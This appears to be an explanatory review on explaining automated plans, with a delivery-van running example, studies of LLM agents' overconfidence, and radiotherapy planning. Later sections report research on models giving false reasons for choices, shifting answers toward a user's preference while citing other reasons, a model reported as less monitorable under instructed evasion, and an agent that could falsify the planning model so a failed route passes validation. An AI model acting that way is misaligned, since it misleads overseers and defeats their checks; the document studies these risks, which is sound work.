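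A planner that assumes fixed driving times would never suggest the courier. In its model, the van is always on time, so the statement "this plan meets every deadline" is true, and a validator using the same model would confirm it. In practice, the plan fails one morning in five, but a dispatcher who reads that statement has no reason to look for an alternative.

The €500 loss and the probability of 0.2 are also uncertain. With the loss fixed at €500, the courier is worth paying for as long as the chance of a slow drive is above 14%. If the company got its figure of 20% from 20 slow mornings out of 100, a rough 95% interval runs from 12% to 28%, so the van alone might still be the better choice. With 200 slow mornings out of 1,000, the estimate is still 20%, but the interval is about 17.5% to 22.5%. The case for the courier is then much firmer, because the whole interval is above 14%.

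### What to tell the dispatcher

The dispatcher has to decide whether to pay for the courier and what to do if something goes wrong. A useful explanation might read:

> The plan is to send B's parcel by courier for €60 and A's by van. This should meet both deadlines on 98 mornings in 100, compared with 80 for the van alone. The estimate for the van assumes the drive to B is slow one morning in five, as it was on 20 of the last 100. If the courier has not collected B's parcel by minute 3, the van will take both parcels and go to B first. The van alone would be cheaper if a failure cost less than €333, or if the drive were slow on fewer than 14 mornings in 100.

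The explanation should give the chance of success for both the plan and the alternative, since 98% would be a poor reason to pay €60 if the van alone achieved 97%. Stating the assumption about slow mornings lets the dispatcher correct it. For example, a dispatcher who knows that schools are closed this week may think a slow drive much less likely.

The missing courier at minute 3 is a replanning trigger, an observation that shows the plan's assumptions have failed. The explanation pairs it with a fallback so that the driver knows what to do. The timing matters because a van that leaves at minute 3 reaches A at minute 88 on a normal morning, 2 minutes before the deadline, but one that waits until minute 10 is certain to be late.

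The last sentence shows the dispatcher how much a number must change before another plan becomes the better choice. Someone who thinks a failure costs between €400 and €800 can accept the recommendation without working out the exact figure. If the range were €200 to €800, it would be worth finding out more.

### When to replan and when to carry on

People also have questions once a plan is under way. Fox and colleagues interpret "Why do I need to replan at this point?" as asking which of the facts the plan depended on has turned out to be false. They describe software that lists these facts by taking the preconditions of every action in the plan and keeping those that the problem description treats as fixed. It then monitors them and the objects they mention, and notifies the planner if any change.

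In their example, an underwater vehicle has to inspect a series of points. About 215 units of time into the mission, it detects that it cannot travel directly between two waypoints. The plan uses that connection at about 401, so the software can report the problem and the action it will affect about 186 units in advance. A simpler system might not detect the blocked route until the vehicle reached it, when there might be no efficient way round.

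For a van carrying both parcels, the list would include the facts that the road to B and the ring road are open to it. If the ring road closed while the van was driving to B, the planner would detect at once that the second half of the plan could not work.

The list would not include the bridge's closure, because no action in the plan uses the bridge. If the bridge reopened, the software would send no notification, and the van would reach A at minute 85 instead of minute 55. The method detects when a plan no longer works, but not when a better one becomes available. To detect that too, the software would also have to monitor the facts that ruled out better plans. A planner can identify those facts when it answers "Why not A first?"

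The opposite question is "Why do I not need to replan?" If the van is 3 minutes behind schedule halfway to B, it doesn't need a new plan because the current one still works with a delay of up to 5 minutes.

Fox and colleagues warn against replanning continuously whenever the world differs from the plan. They suggest looking to research on temporal networks, which represent a plan as a set of limits on the time between events. Some of this research examines whether a system can adjust the timing of later actions to meet its deadlines, whatever the uncertain durations turn out to be. A plan that sends both parcels in one van would fail this test, because if the drive to B takes 55 minutes, no later adjustment can get the parcel there by minute 50.

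### Explaining a policy

The instruction to wait for the courier until minute 3 and then take both parcels is a small policy. In larger problems, the policy is too big for anyone to read in full. In *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies*, Khan, Poupart and Black built a policy for advising university students on courses that covered 117.4 million states. Saulières reviews more than 250 papers on systems that learn policies by trial and error. Some methods turn the policy into a readable form such as a decision tree, some summarise it with example situations, and others explain one action at a time.

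One way to explain a single action is to report how often it leads to good or bad states. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, start from the fact that the value of a policy is a sum:

V = Σ λ(s) × r(s),

where λ(s) is the expected number of times the policy reaches situation s, and r(s) is the reward there. With a negative reward for each cost, the courier plan's value is (0.98 × 0) + (0.02 × −500) + (1 × −60) = −70. The van alone has a value of −100.

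The method then looks for the fewest facts that prove the action is best. For every fact it leaves out, it assumes the worst possible reward. With no facts, the courier plan would be worth −500 − 60 = −560. Adding the fact that the plan meets both deadlines 0.98 times raises the value to −70, which is higher than −100, so this fact is enough.

The resulting sentence would describe the courier plan as likely to meet both deadlines "about 0.98 times, which is as high as any other action". A stronger template requires a frequency at least double the next highest, and 0.98 is not double 0.80. The sentence also leaves out the €60 fee, because it is already an assumption in the proof. The dispatcher has to justify the fee, so this is probably the wrong thing to omit.

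Splitting the expected cost into parts solves that problem:

| Part of the expected cost | Van alone | With the courier |
|---|---|---|
| Courier's fee | €0 | €60 |
| Loss from missed deadlines | €100 | €10 |
| Total | €100 | €70 |

The dispatcher can now see that the company spends €60 to avoid €90 of expected losses. Saulières lists this approach, called reward decomposition, as one way to explain an action. It works well when the reader understands the parts, such as fees and late deliveries.

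Adding the parts together is harder when they have no common unit. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) therefore has the planner state the trade-off. *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (Garlan, 2021) gives the example of a robot whose route takes 5 minutes, with 0.2 expected collisions and some intrusion into people's offices. The explanation compares this with a 4-minute route that has 0.4 expected collisions and much more intrusion, and states that the planner rejected it because the time saved did not justify the added collisions and intrusion.

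The software finds this alternative by searching for a policy that takes less time than the chosen one and is otherwise as good as possible. It avoids alternatives with almost the same figures because they would not show the trade-off clearly. The explanation shows the user a value judgement that they may reject. For example, someone carrying a defibrillator might well prefer the faster route.

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot show whether the probabilities and rewards are correct. Naming the trade-off cannot show this either.

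### Studies with passengers, robot users and students

*The value of real-time automated explanations in stochastic planning* (Goldman, Bustin and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest of these user studies, in which 800 people took part online in simulated automated driving. The car's planner had to plan under uncertainty, and software turned the planner's reasoning into notifications during the drive. People who received the notifications reported significantly less misunderstanding than people who had only a changing display.

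Other benefits depended on the person. Understanding rose significantly among people who had used driver-assistance features before, and among newcomers who did not already distrust them. Trust rose only in a narrower group, including people over 60 who had experience with driver assistance and no prior distrust. These subgroup results need repeating, because the more groups researchers compare, the more likely they are to find a difference by chance. The reduction in misunderstanding was also self-reported, and people can feel that they understand a car's behaviour when they do not.

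Garlan reports a study that measured whether people judged plans correctly. Each participant received a set of priorities about travel time, safety and intrusion, and had to decide whether the robot's plan was the best for those priorities. It was the best in 24 of the 48 scenarios. The 50 people in the control group saw the plan and its expected results. The 49 in the other group also saw the trade-off explanation.

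People with the explanation were 3.8 times more likely to be correct (95% interval 2.03 to 7.12). This figure is presumably an odds ratio, since it comes from a logistic regression. For example, if people were right half the time without the explanation, an odds ratio of 3.8 would mean they were right about 79% of the time with it. Their confidence also rose by 0.42 on a five-point scale.

The control group shows how people can respond to a risk estimate given on its own. These participants also saw the expected number of collisions, yet they tended to agree with the robot even when its plan did not suit their priorities. The number did not help them much, probably because they had nothing to compare it with. People cannot judge whether 0.2 expected collisions is high or low until they know how the other routes compare.

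Students in Khan and colleagues' course-advising study also sometimes wanted comparisons. Thirty-seven students each rated three recommendations. A typical explanation was that a pair of courses was likely to lead to completing the degree requirements "about 0.86 times". In 59% of the 111 cases, students said they understood the explanation without further information, and in the rest they also wanted the figures for some other courses. A few asked how large the sample was before judging whether the number was accurate, which was sensible, as the calculation with 100 and 1,000 mornings shows.

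Students initially disagreed with 26 of the recommendations, and the explanation changed their minds in nine cases. In most of the other cases, students wanted the system to consider things it had left out, such as their interests and career plans, so a more precise probability would not have persuaded them. The study did not test whether students interpreted 0.86 correctly. The unit "times" is also awkward, because the method's frequencies can exceed 1 in some problems. Where the figure is a probability, "on 86 occasions out of 100" would be clearer, provided the explanation also specifies what kind of occasion is meant.

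*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) reports two further studies in which people strongly preferred its causal explanations to those from other leading systems. This preference does not show that people made better decisions.

### Can language models judge their own plans?

A language-model agent may have no MDP from which to calculate the chance of success. The easiest alternative is to ask the model for a percentage. This is useful only if the percentages are calibrated, so that plans given an 80% chance succeed about 80% of the time, and if they also distinguish plans that will succeed from plans that will fail. An agent that answers "80%" every morning is perfectly calibrated if the van succeeds on 80 mornings in 100, but its answers don't help the dispatcher decide which mornings need a courier.

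*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 100 difficult programming tasks. One agent attempted each task, and a second agent using the same model estimated the chance of success before, during or after the work. The last two columns of the table give the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 0.5.

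| Model | Actual success | Predicted after the work | Told apart, before | Told apart, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

After the work was done, all three models were badly overconfident and barely better than guessing at telling successes from failures. They did slightly better before the work began. Each difference is too small to be reliable on its own, but Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking solution drew attention away from the difficulty of the task.

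Confidence estimates made during the work would be a poor basis for deciding when to replan. Confidence fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, but it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. A specific fact, such as a missing courier or a closed road, is a much better reason to change a plan.

Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. GPT's estimates fell almost equally for good and bad work. A simple statistical correction based on past results would have calibrated them better, though it could not have made them better at distinguishing good work from bad. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for bad work, which is the more useful effect, but the sample was too small to be sure of this difference.

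Newer models still overestimate their chances of success. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked three models to predict their success on computer tasks before starting. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with publicly available weights, was too optimistic by 13 to 15 percentage points, and two much smaller models by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and a small model both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts (81%) while the small model failed all 32, so a dispatcher who saw only the predictions could not have known which one to believe.

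Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident, and that several leading ones became more so as they worked through tasks with many steps. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, but the inflated estimates led to bad choices. In the delivery example, a planner that put the van's chance of success at 95% instead of 80% would calculate an expected loss of €25 and, with reasoning that looked faultless, reject the €60 courier.

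Training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small language model at each step with 1 − (c − Y)², where c is its stated confidence and Y is 1 if the whole task eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. The model earns the most on average by stating the true chance of success. If that chance is 0.8, stating 0.8 earns an average of 0.84, while stating 1 earns 0.80.

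On simulated household tasks, the training reduced calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate across groups of similar estimates. The trained model could identify from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it still had difficulty distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Such a model might warn the dispatcher that today's delivery is difficult but be unable to predict which of two routes is more likely to work.

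Until stated confidence becomes more reliable, an explanation should also include the agent's record. "The agent estimates a 75% chance of success, but only 40 of its last 100 plans with similar estimates worked" is far more useful than the estimate alone.

### Too much information, or too little trust?

Explanations full of probabilities and conditions may overload people, especially in a moving car, and *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024) notes how difficult it is to judge a person's mental capacity in real time. The amount of detail should therefore depend on the decision. A passenger who cannot change the route may need only "slowing down, possible cyclist ahead", while an engineer can examine the probabilities later.

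The explanation should include a number if it could change what the dispatcher does. The chance of a slow drive belongs there because it determines whether to pay for the courier. A 1-in-10,000 chance of a burst tyre can be left out unless the company has a sensible way to prepare for it. The planner can keep such details available for anyone who asks.

Reporting uncertainty can also lower a planner's success rate. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of making agents report their uncertainty. Across five models and five sets of tasks, average success fell from 28.6% with the simplest method to 27.0% with the most detailed. The drop is small, but it is a reason to ask for uncertainty at a few important decisions instead of at every step.

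The other objection is that people will trust a good plan less if they hear how it might fail, but sometimes they should. If a dispatcher believed that the van always met its deadlines, learning that it fails on 20 mornings in 100 makes their trust better calibrated. But the dispatcher would be wrong to reject the courier plan because it fails on 2 mornings in 100 and then choose the van alone. Giving both failure rates together makes that mistake less likely.

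The user studies offer little support for the fear that people will reject good plans, since Garlan's control group accepted the robot's routes too readily even though they saw the expected number of collisions. But both of his groups saw those figures, so the study cannot show how people would have reacted without them. A direct test would present the same good and bad plans with and without stating the chance of failure, and count how many of each people accepted.

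## Checking a plan, justifying it, and reporting how it was produced

A dispatcher who wants to know whether a plan will work may not need an explanation. A validator could prove that the plan works, or the company could use the planner for a year and count the late deliveries. If the results are good, the reasons for each plan can seem irrelevant.

This view has defenders in medicine and machine learning. The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors often rely on treatments nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, asked in 2020 whether an AI surgeon that cures 90% of patients but can't explain itself should be illegal, if the alternative is a human surgeon who can explain but cures 80%.

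Applied to plans, the argument has three steps:

1. People ask for an explanation because they want to know whether the plan is good.
2. A proof or a trial answers that question more reliably than an explanation does.
3. So when a proof or good trial results are available, an explanation isn't worth its cost.

The second step is often right, since explanations can persuade people to accept bad plans. But proofs and trials also leave things out, and people want explanations for reasons besides the one in the first step.

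### What a validator does with the van's plan

A validator works through the plan from the initial state. For each action, it checks whether the preconditions hold and then updates the state. At the end, it checks whether the final state satisfies the goal.

| Action | Preconditions tested | State afterwards | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive from the depot to B | Van at depot; road open to it | Van at B, minute 40 | |
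| Unload B's medicine | Van at B; medicine on board | B has its medicine, minute 40 | 50: met |
| Drive to A by the ring road | Van at B; ring road open to it | Van at A, minute 85 | |
| Unload A's medicine | Van at A; medicine on board | A has its medicine, minute 85 | 90: met |

Both clinics get their medicine in time, so the plan is valid. The dispatcher's route fails at its third action, driving over the bridge, because the bridge isn't open to the van. If the van takes the ring road from A instead, every action is possible, but B gets its medicine at minute 65, after the deadline.

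A failed test already gives a small explanation of what is wrong with a plan. Fox and colleagues point out that an existing validator, VAL, reports which of an action's preconditions is not met. They also propose using VAL to compare plans by a measure the planner didn't use. For example, if the planner minimised driving time but the dispatcher cares about fuel, VAL could add up the fuel for each route.

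### Bad plans that pass

A plan can pass every test and still be bad, for three different reasons.

First, the model may not match the world. For example, the bridge may have reopened without anyone updating the record, or the model may leave out rush hour.

The goals may also be wrong. Suppose someone swaps the two deadlines by mistake, giving A 50 minutes and B 90. The validator will then accept a plan that goes to A first and reaches B via the ring road at minute 65, although B needs its medicine by minute 50.

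Finally, a valid plan may not be the best one. If the van waits at B for five minutes for no reason, it reaches A at minute 90, exactly on the deadline. The validator accepts this plan too, because it checks a single plan without comparing it with others.

Showing that no better plan exists takes a different kind of proof. With four candidates, someone can check them all. On a larger network, a search algorithm such as A\* can provide a guarantee. A\* ranks each partial route by its cost so far plus an estimate of the cost remaining. If the estimate is zero at the goal and never falls by more than the cost of the step taken, the first complete route A\* selects has the lowest cost.

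Another way is to set a cost limit just below the plan's cost and prove that the problem then has no solution. Chakraborti and colleagues describe certificates of this kind, which cover every state reachable from the start. For the mistaken 30-minute deadline at B, a certificate need only show that the clock reads at least 40 in every reachable state where B has its medicine. Chakraborti and colleagues say certificates are not meant for end users. Those for realistic problems can be very complicated, and a dispatcher would need someone to explain them.

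Trials avoid some of these problems because they test the planner in the real world, including at rush hour. But their results apply only to similar conditions. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on arithmetic problems with up to 15 operations. It solved 98.8% of the problems with 15 operations but only 58.0% of those with 23. A trial limited to the shorter problems would have missed this drop.

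An average can also hide who the failures affect. A planner that makes 95 of 100 deliveries on time has the same on-time rate whether the five late ones are spread across the city or all go to the same clinic.

### What a perfect validator would leave unexplained

If the model matches the world, the goals are right, and the validator makes no mistakes, trust is a much weaker reason to explain the plan. A dispatcher who knows what "valid" covers can accept the plan without following the arithmetic, as people do when they use a calculator.

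Collaboration, accountability and uncertainty are still reasons to explain a plan after it has been checked. A dispatcher who thinks the bridge is open could suggest six routes over it and have them all rejected. Learning that the bridge is closed would prevent this and might lead to a useful suggestion. Clinic A can accept that the plan is valid and still ask who decided that B's delivery was more urgent. The check gives the same result whether a plan has five minutes to spare or none, so the dispatcher still has to find out how much delay the plan can absorb.

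The objection holds in some settings, where a good record and an automatic check are enough. For example, if software plans how robots move empty crates around a warehouse at night, nobody needs to edit the plan, no outsider is owed reasons for it, and a failure has minor consequences.

Hinton's example is persuasive because the patient only has to choose between two surgeons, and cure rates are the right information for that choice. A patient deciding whether to have surgery at all also needs to know how the operation would affect the life they want to lead.

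### A correct plan with a false reason

Suppose a language-model agent reads an email asking for deliveries "to B and A". It plans to visit B first and explains that the bridge is closed and that going to A first would make B late. All of this is true, and a validator confirms it. But the agent chose the order because the email named B first, not because of the bridge.

The explanation is a sound justification, because it shows that the plan is good, but it isn't faithful to how the agent chose the plan. For today's delivery, this makes no difference. Tomorrow, the email lists the deliveries as "to A and B", so the agent sends the van to A first and B's medicine arrives 15 minutes late. The dispatcher had no warning, because the reason the agent gave would again have sent the van to B first.

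Real agents can be just as sensitive to order. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) gave three language models 40 customer-service tasks in which an agent could usefully look up either of two records first. When they reversed the list of records without changing the records themselves, the share of runs that began with the record originally at the top fell by 63 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task. With GPT-5.6 Luna on retail tasks, it fell from 96.7% to zero. Li and colleagues did not ask the agents for their reasons, but an agent could easily have given a sensible one that didn't mention the list.

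Whether someone needs a faithful explanation depends on their question.

| Question | What answers it |
|---|---|
| Will today's plan work? | A check or a justification |
| What goes wrong if I change the order? | A justification |
| Will the agent choose well next week? | A faithful explanation, or trials under next week's conditions |
| Did the agent favour B because B's manager wrote the email? | A faithful explanation |
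| What procedure did you actually apply to my case? | A faithful explanation |

The last question is the one the Court of Justice addressed in its ruling on credit scoring.

With a classical planner, the gap between justifying a plan and reporting how it was produced is small. The planner's search uses the roads, times and deadlines in the planning model, so a justification drawn from the model includes facts the search depended on, even if it leaves out the order in which the search used them. A language model may have produced its plan without using any of those facts.

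### Does written reasoning show what determined the answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), this reasoning is a faithful explanation only if everything in the request that affects the answer does so through the written reasoning. If something in the request changes the answer directly, the reasoning may merely rationalise a choice the model made on other grounds.

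Researchers often test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, described the influence of such a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training. Another 2025 study, which used six kinds of hint, found rates of 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

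*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the six-hint test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for the least faithful model to 89.9% for the most faithful. Part of that spread may come from the difficulty of judging what counts as an acknowledgement. In related work, Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart. That is far less than the 50-point gap between the most and least faithful models, so the models probably do differ in faithfulness.

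How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. Sycophancy hints suggest an answer the user favours, and models acknowledged only 53.9% of those that changed their answers. If a dispatcher says "I'd go to A first", the agent might change its plan to match that preference and then cite traffic as the reason.

Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. A keyword search is crude, but the difference is large, and most users read only the final answer.

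### Asking the model afterwards

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested models' later explanations more directly. They asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, a list that almost always included Einstein. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, that gave a reason to leave Einstein out. Some reasons were extreme, such as a hatred of humans, and others were plausible, such as pseudoscientific groups' use of Einstein's name. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model why it hadn't mentioned him.

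They used 50 questions of this kind, with 100 runs per question in each condition. Without an inserted reason, all three models included the expected name more than 99% of the time.

| Model | Included the name, extreme reason | Gave that reason when asked | Included the name, plausible reason | Gave that reason when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 5.1% | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 17.9% | 7.1% | 70.9% |
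| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 1.0% | 13.9% | 14.2% |

The inserted reasons clearly affected the lists, so written reasoning can influence a model's output. But when asked, the models usually gave a different reason, such as wanting to represent a range of fields. These reasons were false, like the van's, but they came from a controlled experiment in which the researchers knew the true cause because they had inserted it.

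The models in the experiment had not produced the inserted sentences themselves, and they might report their own reasoning more accurately. Hao and colleagues also counted an answer as disclosure only if the model presented the inserted reason as its own, so the true disclosure rates could be somewhat higher. Even so, a company should add the reasoning an agent wrote at the time to its decision record, because the agent's later answers are a poor substitute.

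### Right answers from invalid steps

Written reasoning can also contain errors even when the answer is right. These errors are hard to measure when the reasoning is in ordinary English, so some researchers use problems where a program can check every step.

Puduppully and colleagues did this with their arithmetic problems. In one, each salt marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands, so a step that adds the number of manatees where it should add the number of glands still gets the right total, but through invalid reasoning. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the model's correct answers came with invalid reasoning. More than half of these had no errors of form or arithmetic, so a reader who checked only the sums would have missed the mistake.

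In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues found the same thing in a planning task. They trained small models to find paths through mazes, using records of an A\* search as the reasoning. The trained models often produced a correct path after an invalid search record. Further training that rewarded correct paths made them more common, but did not reliably make the search records more valid. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) argues that this is unsurprising, because such training usually rewards only the final answer.

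Both groups also trained models on reasoning taken from unrelated problems. In the mazes, these models did about as well as those trained on correct reasoning, and better on unfamiliar types of maze. In arithmetic, they solved 82% of problems within the range they had trained on, mostly short ones, but only about 17% of longer ones. Always answering zero would have scored about 15%. So training on irrelevant reasoning can be enough for some tasks, but others seem to need relevant reasoning.

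Both experiments used models much smaller than the ones people use for planning. Puduppully and colleagues also stress that they tested whether the reasoning was valid, not whether it was faithful. A model's written reasoning could accurately describe how it reached its answer and still be invalid, or it could be valid but play no part in producing the answer.

Some evidence suggests that written reasoning is more informative on hard tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task well, and evidence that models sometimes keep generating text long after their answer is fixed. A 12-stop delivery route may therefore produce more revealing reasoning than a multiple-choice question, though these hint studies did not test routes.

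Newer models won't necessarily be easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that others are less able to detect problems by reading its reasoning. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI concludes that developers also need ways to audit models without relying on the models' written reasoning.

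### Does the written plan govern what the agent does?

Even a faithful account of how an agent wrote its plan is of limited use if the agent then ignores the plan. Agents often depart from the plans they declare or receive, but actions that match a plan don't prove that the agent followed it. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan from their programming agent's instructions, the agent still went through many of the same stages, apparently because it had learned them in training.

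Li and colleagues show how this can mislead a researcher. They gave agents a plan that prioritised record A, a nearly identical plan that prioritised record B, or no plan. With GPT-5.6 Luna on 96 retail tasks, the agent looked up A first in:

- 90.9% of runs with the plan for A
- 84.9% of runs with no plan
- 0.3% of runs with the plan for B

Switching from one plan to the other changed the result by nearly 91 percentage points, but deleting the plan for A changed it by only 6, because the agent already tended to choose A. Someone who only deleted the plan might conclude that the agent ignores plans. Replacing the plan with a different one, and checking whether the behaviour changes with it, is a better test of whether a plan governs an agent.

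Strong control over one choice did not consistently improve results. Li and colleagues also ran 1,080 complete tasks, in which success with a plan ranged from 19.4 points lower to 8.3 points higher than without one. None of the differences in the two customer-service areas was statistically clear. A single sentence stating the priority was enough to control the first choice in most cases, so these results don't show that agents can follow a plan with many steps.

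Liu and colleagues' results for whole plans are more favourable. All four models fixed more software faults with the standard plan than without it, and repeating the plan every five steps helped. A plan with an important stage missing could be worse than no plan, although badly formatted commands caused some of one model's decline. Agents also overrode instructions that conflicted with their usual behaviour. When the plan put patching before reproducing the fault, one model still reproduced the fault first.

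A plan's influence may also fade as the agent works. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, had a Llama model do 80 simulated household tasks, then replayed the same actions with and without the messages containing the plan and compared the model's internal state. On a scale where 0 means no difference in direction, the average difference was 0.453 before the first action and 0.110 before the second.

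This doesn't show that the model forgot the plan, because the first action already reflected it and both replays included that action. In a Qwen model, the difference grew over time instead. In a separate test, deleting most of the older messages cut success from 56.7% to 22.0%, and keeping the plan while deleting the rest gave 20.7%. The agent apparently needed its record of what it had seen and done, though Mehta and Datta warn that incomplete records make this comparison only descriptive.

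Where a person's approval of a plan matters, software therefore has to compare the agent's actions with the plan as they happen.

### Letting a language model propose and a validator check

A combined system can use a language model's flexibility without relying on its account of itself. For the van, it could work like this:

1. The agent reads the emails and adds facts to the planning model, each with its source. The dispatcher confirms the important ones, such as the bridge closure.
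2. The agent proposes a plan.
3. A validator tests the plan. If it fails, the agent receives the failed condition and tries again.
4. Software writes the explanation from the validator's results. If the dispatcher suggests another route, the software checks that route too.
5. During the delivery, software compares each action with the approved plan and stops the agent if it departs from it.

In the third step, the agent must not be able to change the planning model. Otherwise, it could make a failed route pass by recording the bridge as open.

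The explanation might read:

> The van goes to B first, then takes the ring road to A. The validator confirmed that it reaches B at minute 40 and A at minute 85. Your route over the bridge fails because Monday's email from the highways office lists the bridge as closed to vans. If that email is out of date, you can correct the record. These checks do not show why the agent proposed this route.

The main argument for such systems used to be accuracy. GPT-3.5 solved none of the planning tasks that Corrêa and colleagues set, and some much newer models still plan better with help. With the combined system in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three of four sets and more than 90% in the fourth, but it did much worse alone. For language models that already plan well alone, the main advantage is a planning model that people can inspect.

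Combined systems also make part of the explanation faithful. If a classical planner searches files written by a language model, the facts in those files determined the plan, although why the model wrote them that way may remain unknown. If the language model writes the plan itself, the validator's results faithfully explain why the system approved it, but not why the model proposed it.

That gap matters when several plans pass validation. Suppose the bridge reopens and the dispatcher updates the record. Going to A first and then over the bridge takes 35 minutes, going to B first and then over the bridge takes 55, and both routes meet the deadlines. An agent that follows the order of names in the email could choose the slower route every time, and the validator would approve it. To prevent this, the system could use a classical planner to find the fastest valid route, or show the dispatcher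 both routes and their times.

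## Clinical treatment and automated driving

An agent that always picks the slower of two valid delivery routes wastes 20 minutes of driving, but a planner that picks the wrong dose of radiation, or the wrong moment to pull out into traffic, can injure someone. Clinical treatment and automated driving leave very different amounts of time for an explanation. An oncologist can usually study a radiotherapy plan before the first session. A car at 50 km/h travels about 42 metres in the three seconds a passenger needs to read a short sentence.

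### Treatment and diagnosis

Unlike a diagnosis, which is a single judgement, treatment is a plan in the sense used here. Each dose or operation changes the patient's state and so affects what the doctor should do next.

Much of the evidence about explanations in medicine comes from diagnosis. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) point out in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* that diagnostic studies usually have an agreed right answer for measuring accuracy. Many treatment decisions have no such answer, including how to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors give fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but after decades of research they still disagree about how much of each to give.

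In a diagnostic experiment that Nagendran and colleagues cite, only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem, which is a direct measure of over-reliance. In a study of sepsis, researchers can easily measure how far the advice moved a doctor's prescription, but they often can't tell whether it moved in the right direction.

### One radiotherapy plan and three people's questions

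In the two main parts of radiotherapy planning, someone first outlines the target and nearby organs on a scan, and then a technologist or a program works out how to deliver the radiation (*A fully automated machine-learning-based workflow for radiation treatment planning in prostate cancer*). For prostate cancer, the plan has to cover the tumour while sparing the bladder, the rectum and the tops of the thigh bones (*AI-driven precision diagnosis and treatment of prostate cancer*). These aims conflict because the organs lie next to the target.

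Suppose a planner proposes 60 gray, the unit of absorbed radiation, in 20 sessions. The figures below are invented.

| | Planner's choice | Alternative | Hospital's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the target that gets the full dose | 98% | 95% | At least 95% |
| Share of the rectum that gets a high dose | 12% | 7% | At most 15% |

A validator would accept both plans. The choice between them depends on how much extra risk to the bowel is worth taking for better coverage of the tumour.

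The physicist needs to know whether the machine will deliver the dose that the software calculated. Recalculating the dose with different software, or measuring it in a plastic model of the body, is a better way to check this than reading any explanation of how the planner chose the plan.

The oncologist asks why the rectum gets 12% when 7% is possible. The answer to this contrastive question is the trade-off in the table, which the oncologist may reject for a patient who already has bowel disease.

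**The patient** asks what the treatment will do to them and whether they have a choice. The figure of 12% means little to most people, so the patient needs to know how likely lasting bowel problems are with each plan and how the plans differ in their chance of controlling the cancer.

All three also depend on the outlines. *A fully automated machine-learning-based workflow* describes target outlining as a persistent weakness of radiotherapy, because specialists draw the outlines differently. If the software misses the edge of the rectum, the true figure could be above 15%, but every later calculation would still give 12%. An explanation should therefore show the outlines on the scan and record who checked them.

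### Real patients and simulated ones

McIntosh and colleagues tested AI-generated treatment plans at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto. Doctors compared each plan with one that people had made in the usual way. The study covered 100 patients, according to *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it?* (2021), a statement from UHN, the hospital network that runs the centre.

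According to the abstract, which the French Institut national du cancer reproduces, doctors found 89% of the machine's plans acceptable and preferred them to the human plans in 72% of comparisons. The median time for the whole planning process fell from 118 hours to 47.

The study began with simulated decisions about past patients and then moved to real treatment. The share of machine plans that were acceptable changed little, from 92% to 86%, but the share that doctors chose fell from 83% to 61%. Hospital Healthcare Europe reports a p-value of 0.02 for this fall and says the researchers could not fully explain it.

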